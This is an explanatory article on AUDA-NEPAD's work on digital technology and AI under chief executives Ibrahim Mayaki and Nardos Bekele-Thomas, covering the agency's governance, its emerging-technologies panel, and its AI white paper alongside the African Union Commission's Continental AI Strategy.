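# Digital technology and AI at AUDA-NEPAD under Ibrahim Mayaki and Nardos Bekele-Thomas

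## The agency and the powers of its chief executive

The African Union Development Agency-NEPAD (AUDA-NEPAD) is the development agency of the African Union, an organisation of 55 African states. It is based in South Africa and coordinates programmes in fields such as food security, energy, transport and information technology. In recent years it has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI). Ibrahim Mayaki, a former prime minister of Niger, led the agency and its forerunners from January 2009 to April 2022. Nardos Bekele-Thomas has led it since 1 May 2022, after a long career at the United Nations.

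The chief executive answers to heads of state, works on the same issues as the African Union's own secretariat in Addis Ababa, and depends on money that other people decide to give. The office is therefore too weak for Mayaki and Bekele-Thomas to deserve credit or blame for everything in African Union papers on AI.

### From a programme to an agency

NEPAD, the New Partnership for Africa's Development, began in July 2001 as a programme of the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor. The leaders of Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa were responsible for steering it, and a secretariat coordinated the work. The Kenyan newspaper Nation's report on the early 2010 summit, *African leaders dissolve Nepad as Addis meeting closes*, lists NEPAD's aims as ending poverty, promoting prosperity and halting Africa's marginalisation in the world economy.

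African leaders took years to settle where that secretariat belonged. In the African Union's *Decision on the Integration of the New Partnership for Africa's Development*, they traced their plan to fold NEPAD into the Union back to a summit in Maputo in July 2003. A brainstorming meeting in Algiers followed in March 2007 and a review summit in Dakar in April 2008. Early in 2008, a year before Mayaki took over, the government of Mozambique recalled the secretariat's chief executive, Firmino Mucavele, a Mozambican. In the African Union's *Decision on the Report of Heads of State and Government Implementation Committee*, the heads of state noted the recall and the secretariat's "poor financial situation", and agreed that the countries on NEPAD's steering body should pay their arrears.

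On 2 February 2010 the heads of state replaced the secretariat with a NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency. They kept the programme and its name, so The Nation overstated the change when it described this as dissolving NEPAD. The newspaper said the decision followed sharp criticism that NEPAD had not delivered a single project in a decade. That charge is harder to judge, because the newspaper does not say how many projects NEPAD had attempted, but it does show the poor reputation that the new agency had to overcome.

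*About NEPAD*, a page by the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa (UNECA), calls the new agency a technical body of the African Union, which in practice means that it does specialist work on priorities set by political leaders. Its first task was to coordinate the implementation of regional and continental programmes. The African Union (2010) added four more: raising resources and finding partners, conducting research, monitoring and evaluating projects, and advocating the vision and principles of the Union and of NEPAD. None of these tasks gives the agency power to make rules. Because advocacy is one of them, giving speeches about technology is part of the chief executive's job.

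The transformation of 2018-19 turned this body into AUDA-NEPAD. The agency's *STC Adopts African Union Development Agency-NEPAD Statute* (2019) reports that the change gave it a statute and its own legal identity. Its work stayed much the same. The African Union's *NEPAD / AU Development Agency* gives the agency's first task as "incubating" projects that show a continental plan can work in a particular country, followed by sharing knowledge between countries and seeking partners and money. Two of the agency's programme areas cover digital matters. One is infrastructure, which includes information and communications technology alongside energy, water and transport, and the other combines science, technology and innovation with industrialisation.

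The tasks that the heads of state gave the agency in February 2022 give a better idea of its daily work. In the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of 30th and 31st Forums*, which also covers AUDA-NEPAD, they asked the agency to help pilot a tool for tracking health financing and to find investment for cross-border water projects. They also wanted it to help member states plan for rural areas and to have its own development fund running by the end of 2023. These tasks involve coordination, fundraising and advice, and almost all of them depend on the consent or budgets of others.

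### Who decides what

The Assembly of heads of state and government is the African Union's highest authority. Below it, the Executive Council, made up of ministers, handles much of the business that does not require the leaders themselves. For example, the Executive Council adopted AUDA-NEPAD's legal instruments. The Assembly noted the adoption in the *Decision on the Report of the NEPAD Heads of State* in February 2020, and then ordered amendments to the instruments.

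AUDA-NEPAD has its own direct channel to the Assembly through the Heads of State and Government Orientation Committee, a sub-committee of the Assembly. Its 33 members are five countries from each of Africa's five regions and a head of state for each of the eight regional economic communities, such as ECOWAS in West Africa. The five countries that started NEPAD have permanent seats. The committee gives the agency political direction, and its chair reports to the Assembly, but the committee's recommendations need the Assembly's endorsement.

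Presidents meet rarely, so a Steering Committee of their personal representatives oversees the agency between summits. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Governance*, officials from the African Development Bank, the United Nations Development Programme and several other institutions attend its meetings as observers. The Assembly reasserted the Orientation Committee's "essential role" in February 2022. The African Union's page on the agency still gives January 2018 as the date for disbanding that committee, but this did not happen.

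The division of authority between the agency and the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat in Addis Ababa, is unclear. In 2010 the African Union gave the Commission's chairperson "supervisory authority" over the new agency but also promised the agency the flexibility it needed to do its work, and these two commitments are in tension. Ten years later the heads of state weakened one of the Commission's links to the agency by replacing its chairperson as co-chair of the Steering Committee with the chairperson of the Union, who is a serving head of state. By May 2022 the two co-chairs were advisers to the presidents of Rwanda and Senegal.

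None of this settled how the Commission and AUDA-NEPAD should divide their work. In February 2020 the Assembly called on them to keep harmonising their work programmes "to prevent duplication of roles". It repeated the call in nearly the same words in February 2022, which suggests that the problem remained.

Work on AI illustrates the intended division of labour, in which continental policy comes through the Commission and the ministers, and AUDA-NEPAD provides expert advice and plans for putting that policy into practice. The Commission led the drafting of the Continental AI Strategy, which the Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. AUDA-NEPAD drafted a white paper through an expert panel and later produced a roadmap to complement the strategy.

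### Why the agency cannot bind a state

A white paper on tourism security, for example, took this route to the Assembly with the Orientation Committee's business. In its February 2022 decision, the African Union "welcomed" the paper and asked AUDA-NEPAD and the United Nations tourism organisation to support member states in implementing it. Governments could ask for help with the paper, but none had to act on it.

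The rest of the text also shows that the heads of state can give orders to their agency but mostly encourage one another. The Assembly directs AUDA-NEPAD to report twice a year on investment in water projects. On health financing, it urges member states to support the pilot.

Under the African Union's rules, the Assembly can issue regulations and directives that oblige member states to act, as well as non-binding recommendations and declarations. AUDA-NEPAD does not have these powers. It can write a model policy, find a funder for it, run a trial in a willing country and publish the results, but a national government has to adopt the policy before it becomes law.

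The chief executive's power is also limited by funding. In 2010 the African Union allowed the agency to draw on the Commission's statutory budget and voluntary contributions from member states, and to receive additional support from development partners and the private sector. A chief executive who wants to start something new, such as a programme on AI, therefore has to persuade either governments that may already be in arrears or outside funders with their own priorities. It can be hard to tell whether a project exists because the chief executive chose it or because a donor was willing to pay for it.

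### Choosing a chief executive

The African Union has changed how it fills the post since Mayaki got it, and the change is some indication of whom the chief executive has to please. After Mucavele's recall in 2008, the Assembly told the chairperson of the Commission to appoint a successor in consultation with the chair of NEPAD's heads of state committee. A panel representing these two, the chair of the Union and NEPAD's five founding countries was to draw up the final shortlist.

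Mayaki described his authority in the same terms. He presented his credentials to the South African government on 7 September 2009, some months after taking up the post, and said that the Commission's chairperson, Jean Ping, had mandated him to take "full and effective charge" of the secretariat. *Ebrahim receives credentials from NEPAD Secretariat CEO* (2009), a report by the South African government's news service, SAnews, counts him as the third chief executive, after Wiseman Nkuhlu of South Africa and Mucavele, with an acting head in between.

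By the time the African Union came to replace Mayaki, the final decision on the appointment had moved to the heads of state. The Commission ran the recruitment, and the Assembly encouraged member states to get their citizens to apply. The Orientation Committee then recommended a candidate, whom the Assembly endorsed for a four-year term. Bekele-Thomas holds the post on those terms, and African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair* (2026) reports that the Assembly gave her a second four-year term in February 2026.

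The Assembly put Bekele-Thomas in full charge of the secretariat and made her the institution's legal representative. She therefore manages the staff and has considerable say over what the agency works on from month to month. A less visible power of the chief executive is drafting proposals for the heads of state. When they created the planning and coordinating agency in 2010, they wanted the chief executive to work out with the Commission, within about five months, how it would start up and function. Mayaki thus had a large hand in designing the body he would run. The heads of state meet once or twice a year and can accept, amend or ignore a proposal, but they seldom write one. A chief executive who keeps bringing them the same subject has a fair chance of getting it onto the agenda.

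Time in office also strengthens the chief executive. In 2020 the Assembly elected the Orientation Committee's leadership for a single two-year term, which it later extended by a year. A chief executive with a four-year mandate will normally outlast the president who chairs the committee, and Mayaki, who served more than thirteen years, outlasted several.

### The two leaders and the handover of 2022

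Mayaki came to NEPAD as a politician who had already run a government, which was useful in a post that depends so much on getting presidents to listen. The colleagues who saw him off in 2022 praised him above all for turning NEPAD's secretariat into a development agency.

Bekele-Thomas, an Ethiopian, rose through the United Nations system. UN Global Compact's *H.E. Madam Nardos Bekele-Thomas* traces her career from Ethiopia in 1974 through New York, India, Bhutan and the Comoros. In Benin in the early 1990s she sat on a presidential advisory group and helped to design a programme for the poor. She advised the government of Uganda on decentralisation and private business from 1994 to 1998. Later she was resident coordinator, the UN's most senior development official in a country, in Benin and Kenya. In 2016 she was senior director of the office of the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and she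 then became resident coordinator in South Africa, where AUDA-NEPAD has its headquarters. She has a master's degree in economics from New York University. Her background is in development economics and managing large aid programmes, with a recurring interest in private enterprise and in work for women and young people, and the biography lists no technology post.

In February 2020 the Assembly extended Mayaki's appointment until a successor was in place and urged the Commission to finish the recruitment within a year. The Commission did not, and the African Union (2021) extended his term again the following February, so he spent his last two years in the post on open-ended extensions.

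The Assembly endorsed Bekele-Thomas at its session of 5-6 February 2022, and she took office on 1 May as the first woman to lead the agency. She and Mayaki met members of the Steering Committee in Johannesburg on 6 and 7 May for a handover retreat, according to the United Nations notice of the change. The African Union published *Ms Nardos Bekele-Thomas, Takes Office as New CEO* (2022) on 10 May to announce her arrival.

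Some accounts mistakenly put the change in 2021, contrary to these official notices, probably because of the Assembly's timetable. In February 2021 the Assembly authorised a smaller mid-year summit to endorse a new chief executive provisionally that July, with the final decision to follow in February 2022. Whatever happened at the July meeting, Mayaki was still in charge at the end of 2021, and the agency's work on technology up to April 2022 took place under him.

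At the retreat, Mayaki called AUDA-NEPAD the only continental development agency in the world. Bekele-Thomas spoke of a "world of crises", the need for a more agile agency, and making ordinary Africans feel they owned Agenda 2063, the African Union's fifty-year development plan. Neither mentioned AI in the remarks that the Union and the United Nations published.

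## Ibrahim Mayaki, 2009-2022: a new mandate and a panel on emerging technologies

By the time Mayaki left, the agency had its own legal identity and a standing panel of experts on new technologies, and its later work on AI relied on both. Neither began with Mayaki, at least formally. The president of Rwanda proposed the reform that led to the new legal identity, and a committee of ministers asked for the expert advice.

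### Turning NEPAD's agency into AUDA-NEPAD

In July 2016 the heads of state asked Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, to study how to reform the African Union. In *The Imperative to Strengthen Our Union*, Kagame (2017) told them that they had adopted more than 1,500 resolutions and had no easy way to tell how many had been carried out. He found that NEPAD's agency and the Commission made plans and raised money separately, sometimes competing for the same funds, and that both worked on industrialisation and infrastructure. He recommended integrating NEPAD fully into the Commission, "possibly" as the Union's development agency.

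The heads of state took up the idea within days and dropped the word "possibly", as the African Union's *Annex to Assembly Decision on the Outcome of the Retreat* (2017) shows. That July, in the African Union's *Decision on the Full Integration of AU NEPAD*, they resolved to disband the Orientation Committee from January 2018 and asked the Commission to complete the merger. If they had done this, Mayaki's agency would have become part of the Commission and probably lost its direct access to presidents.

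They changed course after President Macky Sall of Senegal, who chaired the committee they had planned to abolish, reported to them in January 2018. In the African Union's *Decision on the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD)*, they backed the committee and agreed to keep consulting. By July 2018 they had settled on a separate body. In the African Union's *Decision on the Transformation of the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency (NPCA)*, they approved a development agency with "its own legal personality" and added 13 countries to the Orientation Committee. The decisions do not record who persuaded them to drop the merger, though Sall and Mayaki both had an obvious interest in the outcome. Keeping two separate bodies did not address much of Kagame's complaint.

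The heads of state approved the new mandate in November 2018. According to the African Union's *11th AU Extraordinary Summit* (2018), the agency was to "coordinate and execute priority regional and continental projects", strengthen the capacity of member states and regional bodies, give advice and raise money. It would also be the continent's technical point of contact for development partners. "Execute" is the most significant addition, because in 2010 the leaders had asked the agency only to coordinate the implementation of programmes. Legal personality supports the wider role, since it generally allows an organisation to sign contracts and hold funds in its own name.

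The statute that defined this personality took longer. AUDA-NEPAD's *Mandate and Business Plan of the African Union Development Agency-NEPAD* (2019) reports that the agency's staff met in Magaliesburg, South Africa, in January 2019 to draft a business plan. The statute was not ready for the February summit, so the African Union heads of state delegated its approval to the Executive Council. A committee on justice and legal affairs adopted the text in Cairo on 6 May, and the Executive Council adopted it in Niamey on 4-5 July, according to ITREALMS's *OFFICIAL* (2019). Roby (2019), in *Q&A*, an interview with Mayaki for the development news site Devex, dates the agency's launch to the February summit, when it had a name and a mandate but not yet a statute.

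In a March 2019 interview with The Parliament Magazine, Mayaki presented the change as a step in the history of pan-Africanism. He said the movement's original aim was to end colonial rule, and once it had succeeded, the Organisation of African Unity needed a new purpose. NEPAD's founders then pursued economic independence by combining public planning with private investment. He argued that an agency with its own statute would strengthen this "pragmatic ambition" and carry out its programmes more effectively, but he did not name any programme that had suffered because the agency lacked a legal identity.

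Mayaki was more specific with Roby, saying that the new mandate would bring in more money and that the agency would need more staff. It would also connect the Commission, the regional economic communities and the member states. He described the change as "expansion and clarity in mandate", not a difference in nature.

Roby also asked whether the new agency had a priority, and Mayaki declined to choose one. He said that people at education conferences insist that development cannot happen without education, and that he had heard the same about health, energy and the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, uses that last term for the economic changes that AI, 3D printing and similar technologies bring. Mayaki thought the countries that did well were doing reasonably well in every sector. In keeping with this view, he did not put AI at the top of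 the agenda.

### How the expert panel works

The summit that commissioned Kagame's study also gave the agency its role in emerging technologies. Ministers responsible for education, science and technology had asked that the agency, working with the Commission, advise governments on which technologies to look for and what regulation and ethical safeguards these would need. The heads of state endorsed this request in the African Union's *Decision on the New Partnership for Africa's Development (NEPAD)* (2016) and directed the agency to set up a system for obtaining expert advice.

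That system became the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). According to AUDA-NEPAD, the Commission's chairperson, Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, appointed ten experts in December 2016. The panel's chair is Yaye Kène Gassama, a plant biotechnologist and former minister of scientific research in Senegal. Other members have included the head of a Congolese medical research foundation and a scientist from an Egyptian institute of agricultural genetic engineering. Biology is well represented on the panel and featured heavily in its early choices.

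The panel's members decide what to recommend, so Mayaki did not control its conclusions. AUDA-NEPAD and the Commission jointly run the panel's secretariat, and their staff do research, draft text and collect contributions from experts. The members send their reports to the Commission's chairperson, who passes them to the summit through the Union's lower bodies. A single government can also ask for advice if the matter affects regional cooperation. AUDA-NEPAD sets out this arrangement on the panel's page. The agency's staff still have some influence, because by drafting reports they help decide which evidence the experts see.

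The panel began with a survey to find technologies of potential economic importance, and then chose ten as priorities for Africa:

- gene drives
- microgrids
- drones for precision agriculture
- next-generation medicine
- artificial intelligence
- urban agriculture
- synthetic biology, including gene editing
- 3D printing
- next-generation batteries
- water purification

The panel first considered gene drives, drones and microgrids. In the slide presentation *African Union High Level Panel for Emerging Technologies (APET)*, Gassama justified this choice by saying that the three had reached a tipping point of "relevance, maturity and urgency". Drones could help farmers adjust water, fertiliser and pesticide as conditions changed. Microgrids, which supply electricity to a small area, need less capital than extending a national grid, and the cost of solar panels and batteries was falling. The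 case for gene drives rested more on urgency than maturity, since nobody was yet using them against malaria in Africa.

The panel launched its three reports in Kigali on 8 June 2018. At the launch, Gassama called for simpler regulation but acknowledged that people saw risks in the technologies, according to ISAAA's *AU Launches Report on Emerging Technologies Expected to Spur Africa Development* (2018). She wanted more research, with African scientists taking full part and the affected communities closely involved.

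Officials need background knowledge to use reports of this kind, so in December 2018 the agency, working through the panel and with the Commission, launched the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue, named after a Kenyan scholar of innovation. It brings together permanent secretaries, regulators, members of parliament, researchers and company heads for three-day regional or national meetings, with webinars in between. It aims to prepare them to advise their governments on which technologies suit their countries. AUDA-NEPAD's *Background of the Calestous Juma Executive Dialogue (CJED)* has a section on achievements, but it mostly repeats the panel's list of technologies and the story of its first reports. It does not give the number of officials who attended or name a policy that any of them changed.

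### Gene drives: from advice to a programme

Gene drives are the best example of how widely the panel's advice can spread. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to offspring more often than normal inheritance would allow, so it spreads through a population within relatively few generations. Scientists hope to use gene drives to collapse mosquito populations or to stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria. The technology is attractive for Africa because about 90% of the world's 216 million malaria cases in 2016 were south of the Sahara.

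APET's *Gene Drives for Malaria Control and Elimination in Africa* (2018) treats gene drives as an addition to existing methods of mosquito control. According to MESA's summary, *Gene drives for malaria control and elimination in Africa* (2018), the report covers the technology's readiness, the stages of testing it would need, and the social and ethical issues. The panel urged African countries to invest in both developing and regulating gene drives.

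The advice then went to ministers. In January 2018 the Executive Council adopted the recommendations in its technical committees' reports as a block. The ministers were more reserved about the panel itself, taking note of its progress and its analysis of the three technologies and asking the Union and its member states to "harness" them, according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2018). The heads of state's own decision on NEPAD that month does not mention the panel, so AUDA-NEPAD overstates the ministers' decision when it describes it as an endorsement by the heads of state.

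Even so, the ministers' request gave the agency grounds to act. Grey-Johnson, writing as an AUDA-NEPAD director in *Africa leads the way on genetically modified mosquitoes*, says the agency set up a programme with the West African Health Organisation and other partners. The programme brings together malaria specialists, ethics committees and the regulators for health, biosafety and the environment from several countries to work on common guidelines for safety, ethics and risk assessment. The agency had useful experience because it was already helping countries to align their regulation of medicines.

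In April 2022, days before Mayaki's departure, the panel endorsed expanding the West African programme to the whole continent. It also approved the method for a supplementary report on gene drives. A second edition of the original report followed in 2025, according to MESA's *Gene drives for malaria control and elimination in Africa, second edition* (2025).

The advice had produced a regional programme for regulators. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reports that nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. Preparing regulators before a technology arrives is sensible, but the programme therefore cannot yet show any effect on malaria.

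### The panel's AI report

AI was among the panel's ten priorities from the start, but the panel took it up in a later group, with blockchain, next-generation batteries and gene editing. APET's *AI for Africa* (2021) is dated 31 August 2021, more than three and a half years after ministers considered the panel's first analyses.

The report surveys the state of AI in Africa and looks for uses in health care, farming, education and public safety. It discusses obstacles including weak infrastructure, poor digital literacy and ethical problems. It argues for more investment and better coordination of AI policy, according to Cybil Portal's *AI for Africa* (2021). AUDA-NEPAD was therefore involved in continental advice on AI before Bekele-Thomas arrived and before the AI white paper.

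It is much harder to show that Mayaki drove this work. Near the front of the report, he pays tribute to Calestous Juma, whom he calls "an exceptional teacher and thinker". The tribute does not discuss AI or introduce the report's argument. The credits list staff from both AUDA-NEPAD and the Commission. Mayaki deserves some credit as head of an institution that helped produce the report, but there is no good reason to treat its recommendations as his personal views.

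The panel's position was uncertain when Mayaki left. At its April 2022 meeting, members paid him a farewell visit and discussed how to secure steady funding for their secretariat over the next 10 to 20 years. AUDA-NEPAD's *The African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies* (2022) also records Gassama's view that the panel needed to be more visible. One of the two new members at that meeting was William Wasswa of Uganda, who leads a university laboratory for medical imaging and AI and was appointed by the Commission's chairperson, not by Mayaki.

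### Mayaki on factories, leapfrogging and infrastructure

Mayaki made few direct statements about AI. The most useful are in his essay on the new industrial era, where AI is part of an argument about factories. His blog shows no posts after May 2020, more than a year before the panel's AI report, and its last titles are about the pandemic, trade, peace and infrastructure.

In the essay, Mayaki doubts that Africa has to industrialise as Europe did, by first building up manufacturing. He argues that robots are taking over factory work, so manufacturing no longer provides jobs in Europe or Africa. Taken literally, this is wrong, since factories still employ many millions of people on both continents. But the worry behind it is reasonable, because new factories will employ fewer people than they once did if machines do more of the work. He is more cautious about AI, asking only whether anyone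 knows what impact it will have.

He proposes instead a wider idea of industry that includes tourism, logistics and creative work. He cites Nigeria's film industry, which he says employs a million people. He also believes that Africa can "leapfrog" older technologies and go straight to newer ones. Millions of Africans got mobile phones without having had a landline, and many now use the phone as a wallet without having a bank account.

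In another post on the blog, about a book by the economist Carlos Lopes, however, Mayaki calls it worrying that Africa's share of world industrial production fell from 1.9% to 1.5% between 1980 and 2010. He cites Brazil, China and Malaysia as evidence that countries do not emerge from poverty without industrialising. The two posts are compatible if "industrialisation" means any shift to more productive work. But he describes China as having become the world's factory, which makes it a poor example to use if he doubts that Africa needs factories.

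The wider definition also does not account for AI. Mayaki told Toulmin and Soulé, in *The Pandemic Triggered the Questioning of Current Governance Systems in Africa*, that about 20 million young Africans enter the job market each year while only 12 million jobs appear. If robots take factory jobs, most of these people will have to find work in services and a more varied rural economy. But AI can do office and creative work too, and Mayaki did not consider what would happen if it reduced employment in the services he was counting on.

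In another post, Mayaki says infrastructure is the one step Africa cannot leapfrog, and calls for a "big push" of investment. He gives top priority to electricity, because only 43% of households have it, and to drinking water and transport. Yet the essay on the new industrial era names electricity as a field where Africa might repeat the leap it made in telephones.

The best way to reconcile these claims is to separate the service from the older equipment for providing it. A village with a solar microgrid gets electricity without a long power line, but someone still has to pay for the panels and batteries. Mobile phones likewise replaced landlines but still need masts and power. Read this way, Mayaki's position is coherent and fits the panel's interest in microgrids, but it does not support the idea that technology lets poor countries avoid heavy spending. His list of needs leaves out fibre-optic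 cables and data centres, although digital links were part of the infrastructure programme his agency helped to run.

His plan for the money is less convincing. Mayaki estimated that infrastructure investment in Africa fell $130-170 billion short each year. African pension funds and sovereign wealth funds held more than $1.1 trillion, much of it in safe assets such as American government bonds. He calculated that putting 5% of this into African infrastructure would provide about $55 billion.

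The $55 billion would come from accumulated savings, however, while the shortfall recurs every year. When the heads of state noted the campaign in January 2018, they said the funds had already invested about 1.5% of their assets in African infrastructure. Reaching 5% would therefore add roughly $39 billion, less than a third of even the lower estimate for a single year. The funds' assets may grow, but most of the money for the "big push" would have to come from elsewhere.

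Investing in projects would also expose pension funds to more risk than the safe assets they hold. Mayaki recognised this and said that his agency was developing a guarantee scheme with the African Development Bank to protect investors. A guarantee would shift the loss from a failed project to the guarantor, but it would not remove the risk of failure.

### Technology in the pandemic

At an online discussion the agency held in October 2020, Mayaki said that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed the digital divide and that existing systems in health, education, energy and finance were not enough. He pointed to mobile money, a South African e-learning platform and Ugandan women who sold their produce through online markets. He saw the challenge as spreading such local inventions, and thought the agency should find them and direct them to where they would be most valuable. His remarks in AUDA-NEPAD's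 *The Critical Role of Digital Transformation in Africa* (2020) mention the Fourth Industrial Revolution but not AI.

About a year later, he told Toulmin and Soulé that innovation comes from the private sector and that governments that want it must work with companies. He gave the example of mVacciNation, a digital system for managing vaccinations that the agency worked on with the phone companies Vodacom, MTN and Orange. The agency had also created a Digital Academy to help small businesses move out of the informal economy and get finance. When asked to assess the impact of partnerships like mVacciNation, Mayaki described how receptive governments and companies had been but gave no results.

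He also praised Mariana Mazzucato's book *The Entrepreneurial State*, which argues that governments paid for much of the risky research behind famous private products. This seems to conflict with his view that innovation comes from companies, though he may have meant only that African states should be bolder. A government that follows Mazzucato will fund its own research rather than only look for companies to partner with.

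Nanjala Nyabola, a writer on technology and politics in Nairobi, told Soulé and Toulmin in *Nanjala Nyabola* that she had never been "a big champion" of digital transformation, because the phrase implies that technology changes society and leaves out what people do for themselves. She thought many countries that spent heavily on technology during the pandemic would have done more good by using the money to pay doctors and nurses. Kenya had promised every child a laptop but failed to deliver, so pupils had no way to keep up when schools closed.

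Nyabola praised Kenya's digital vaccination records, which people could carry on the phones they already owned. She wanted governments to start from a need and choose the simplest tool for it. Mayaki's examples of mobile money and online markets would probably meet that standard. The October 2020 discussion would meet it less easily, because its report calls a digital transformation agenda "a policy obligation" for many governments, which makes the technology a goal in its own right.

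She also complained that African Union policymakers dealt with governments and ignored citizens, and that they focused on security threats instead of rights when they discussed digital policy. She was criticizing the Union in general, not Mayaki's agency, and Mayaki expected communities to have more say in policy after the pandemic. But the agency's October event fits her description fairly well. The speakers came from the African Union, the United Nations, universities, a South African research council, the World Economic Forum and Mezzanine, a Vodacom company that was also a partner in mVacciNation. No digital rights group was on the panel, and none of the four policy recommendations dealt with privacy or surveillance.

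## Nardos Bekele-Thomas, 2022-2024: AI becomes a stated priority

Experts working for AUDA-NEPAD began to draft an AI strategy for Africa in May 2022, the month Bekele-Thomas took office. AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023) places their first writing workshop in Dakar. Fawzi (2022), who described the Dakar meeting in the Egyptian Gazette, wrote that APET, the expert panel that dates from Mayaki's time, had already recommended such a strategy. Bekele-Thomas therefore inherited the project that became the AI white paper, though nearly all the drafting happened under her.

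### From strategy to white paper

The drafters missed their first two deadlines. In Dakar they outlined five pillars and expected to launch the strategy in early 2023. They met in Kigali from 27 February to 3 March 2023 to finish the text, and AUDA-NEPAD then planned for the heads of state to launch it in January 2024. AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* (2023) announced another meeting in Addis Ababa that August to finalise it. ECDPM, a European think tank on development policy, still expected the African Union to endorse the unpublished strategy at its February 2024 summit.

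That did not happen. On 29 February the agency held an online event to unveil a white paper and a roadmap and ask experts for comments (AUDA-NEPAD, *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa*, 2024). The new labels were more modest. The draft roadmap's title page described it as "contributing towards" a continental strategy. The white paper that AUDA-NEPAD (2024) circulated in April is dated June 2023 and still uses the phrase "this Continental Strategy" for itself in places. The same phrase also appears in the final roadmap of February 2025, AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*.

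The white paper credits APET, the panel's secretariat and a group of 27 experts and researchers, four of them agency staff. The group includes Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Kathleen Siminyu of the Mozilla Foundation in Kenya. The paper does not credit Bekele-Thomas. AUDA-NEPAD counted more than 50 contributors in total. One drafter, the technology entrepreneur Charlette N'Guessan, explained the group's aims in AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023). She wanted governments to use AI for economic growth while keeping control of their countries' data and limiting discrimination.

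Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, supported the work. IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence* does not give the amount. In *A New Dawn*, an article written while the strategy was in preparation, AUDA-NEPAD complained that foreign funding for AI research often draws priorities away from African experts. The paper IDRC funded was written mostly by Africans, which answers part of that complaint, but the agency still needed a foreign funder to produce its advice on African AI.

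### What the white paper proposes

The drafters organised their advice around six themes:

- skills and education
- infrastructure and data
- an enabling environment, which includes regulation and safety
- the AI economy
- partnerships
- monitoring and evaluation

They believed most African countries lacked a comprehensive AI policy. They cited a 2022 index of governments' readiness for AI, in which sub-Saharan Africa averaged 29.38 out of 100, North Africa 38.59 and the world 44.61.

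The white paper recommends a mixture of methods for regulating AI. In *Towards Ethical AI Regulation in Africa*, a review for the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, Fokane identifies four. Industries would write their own codes of conduct, and standards and certification would set benchmarks for them. Governments would choose between binding and voluntary rules according to how much harm a use of AI could do. They would also set up regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The mixture suits countries with small regulators, because companies would do much of the work. But governments would have to judge how harmful a system could be before choosing the rules for it, and those without experienced regulators will find that difficult.

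In the white paper's executive summary, safety mostly means protecting data and making AI systems auditable and explainable. The paper also calls for governments to consider the environmental impact of training AI systems and storing data.

Parts of the introduction follow the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI almost word for word, with Africa in place of Europe. The introduction even keeps a reference to a "Commission Report accompanying this White Paper" on safety and liability, which is a European document. The copying is awkward in a paper that calls for "a common African approach", though governments often borrow from one another's policies. Fokane notes that some analysts warn against importing policies wholesale from richer countries.

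The funding proposals are more specific. The white paper recommends an African Union AI fund of $100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. In the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD turned this into a grant fund and added a $200 million investment fund, which would provide AI companies with $500,000 to $5 million each through share purchases or loans. The investment fund could support 40 to 400 deals. The start-ups' share of the grant fund would come to $14 million a year, or about $250,000 for each member state. France's €1.5 billion investment in AI, cited as an example, is far larger.

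They also proposed an AI research institute, an institute for digital entrepreneurs and a committee to oversee AI partnerships. The timing was poor. In the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees (STCs)* (2024), two weeks before the agency unveiled its papers, the Executive Council cited a moratorium on new structures. It also stressed that its decisions on ministers' reports should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the Union.

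### The Commission's rival process

The Continental AI Strategy and APET came from different groups of ministers. In October 2019, communications ministers met in Sharm El Sheikh and asked member states to form a working group on AI to study a common African position. Egypt chaired the group, which first met in February 2021, according to *Strategy as Governance*, a 2025 editorial by Yilma and Wodajo in *Science and Public Policy*. The editorial adds that little more was heard of the group before the agency's drafting became public in May 2022.

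The Commission's process moved faster from late 2023. Lazzaro (2023) reported in Fortune that experts and ministers met in Ethiopia in November to discuss a framework for the strategy. The ministers approved the framework, and in February 2024 the Executive Council endorsed it and told the Commission to speed up work on the full strategy. The Commission invited comments from 19 to 24 April in the African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024). It had a draft ready for the African Union's online *Validation Workshop of The Draft Continental Strategy On Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) on 9-10 May. The African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO. The Executive Council endorsed the strategy in Accra on 18-19 July.

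In the spring of 2024, AUDA-NEPAD and the African Union Commission were consulting people about separate sets of AI proposals. The agency had started drafting first, but the ministers had instructed the Commission to produce the official strategy.

The two processes had some contact. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) credits Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, with leading the work and lists AUDA-NEPAD as a member of the task force that advised on it. It thanks three agency employees, none of whom appears in the white paper's credits. Its survey of earlier African work mentions APET's 2021 report but not the white paper. However, the footnote for that report leads to the agency's announcement of the Kigali workshop, and the survey's description of the report closely matches what the agency had written there about its draft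 strategy. The Commission evidently knew of the agency's project but presented it as the older report.

Both the agency and the Commission want national AI strategies, better data, more training and support for start-ups. The Commission gives more attention to dangers. Its strategy covers disinformation, surveillance, military uses and job losses, and proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security. In it, the Commission also asks member states to regulate the safety and security of "advanced and complex" AI systems. The agency's papers discuss how to finance African AI companies in more depth than the Commission's strategy does.

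Observers found it hard to tell the two efforts apart. Research Professional News' *Experts call for thoughtful regulation* attributed the agency's draft roadmap to the African Union as a whole. Fokane expected the white paper to make African policy more coherent. This was optimistic because the Commission was working on another text. Yilma and Wodajo wrote that it had been unclear whether the agency's drafting was part of the process the communications ministers had begun.

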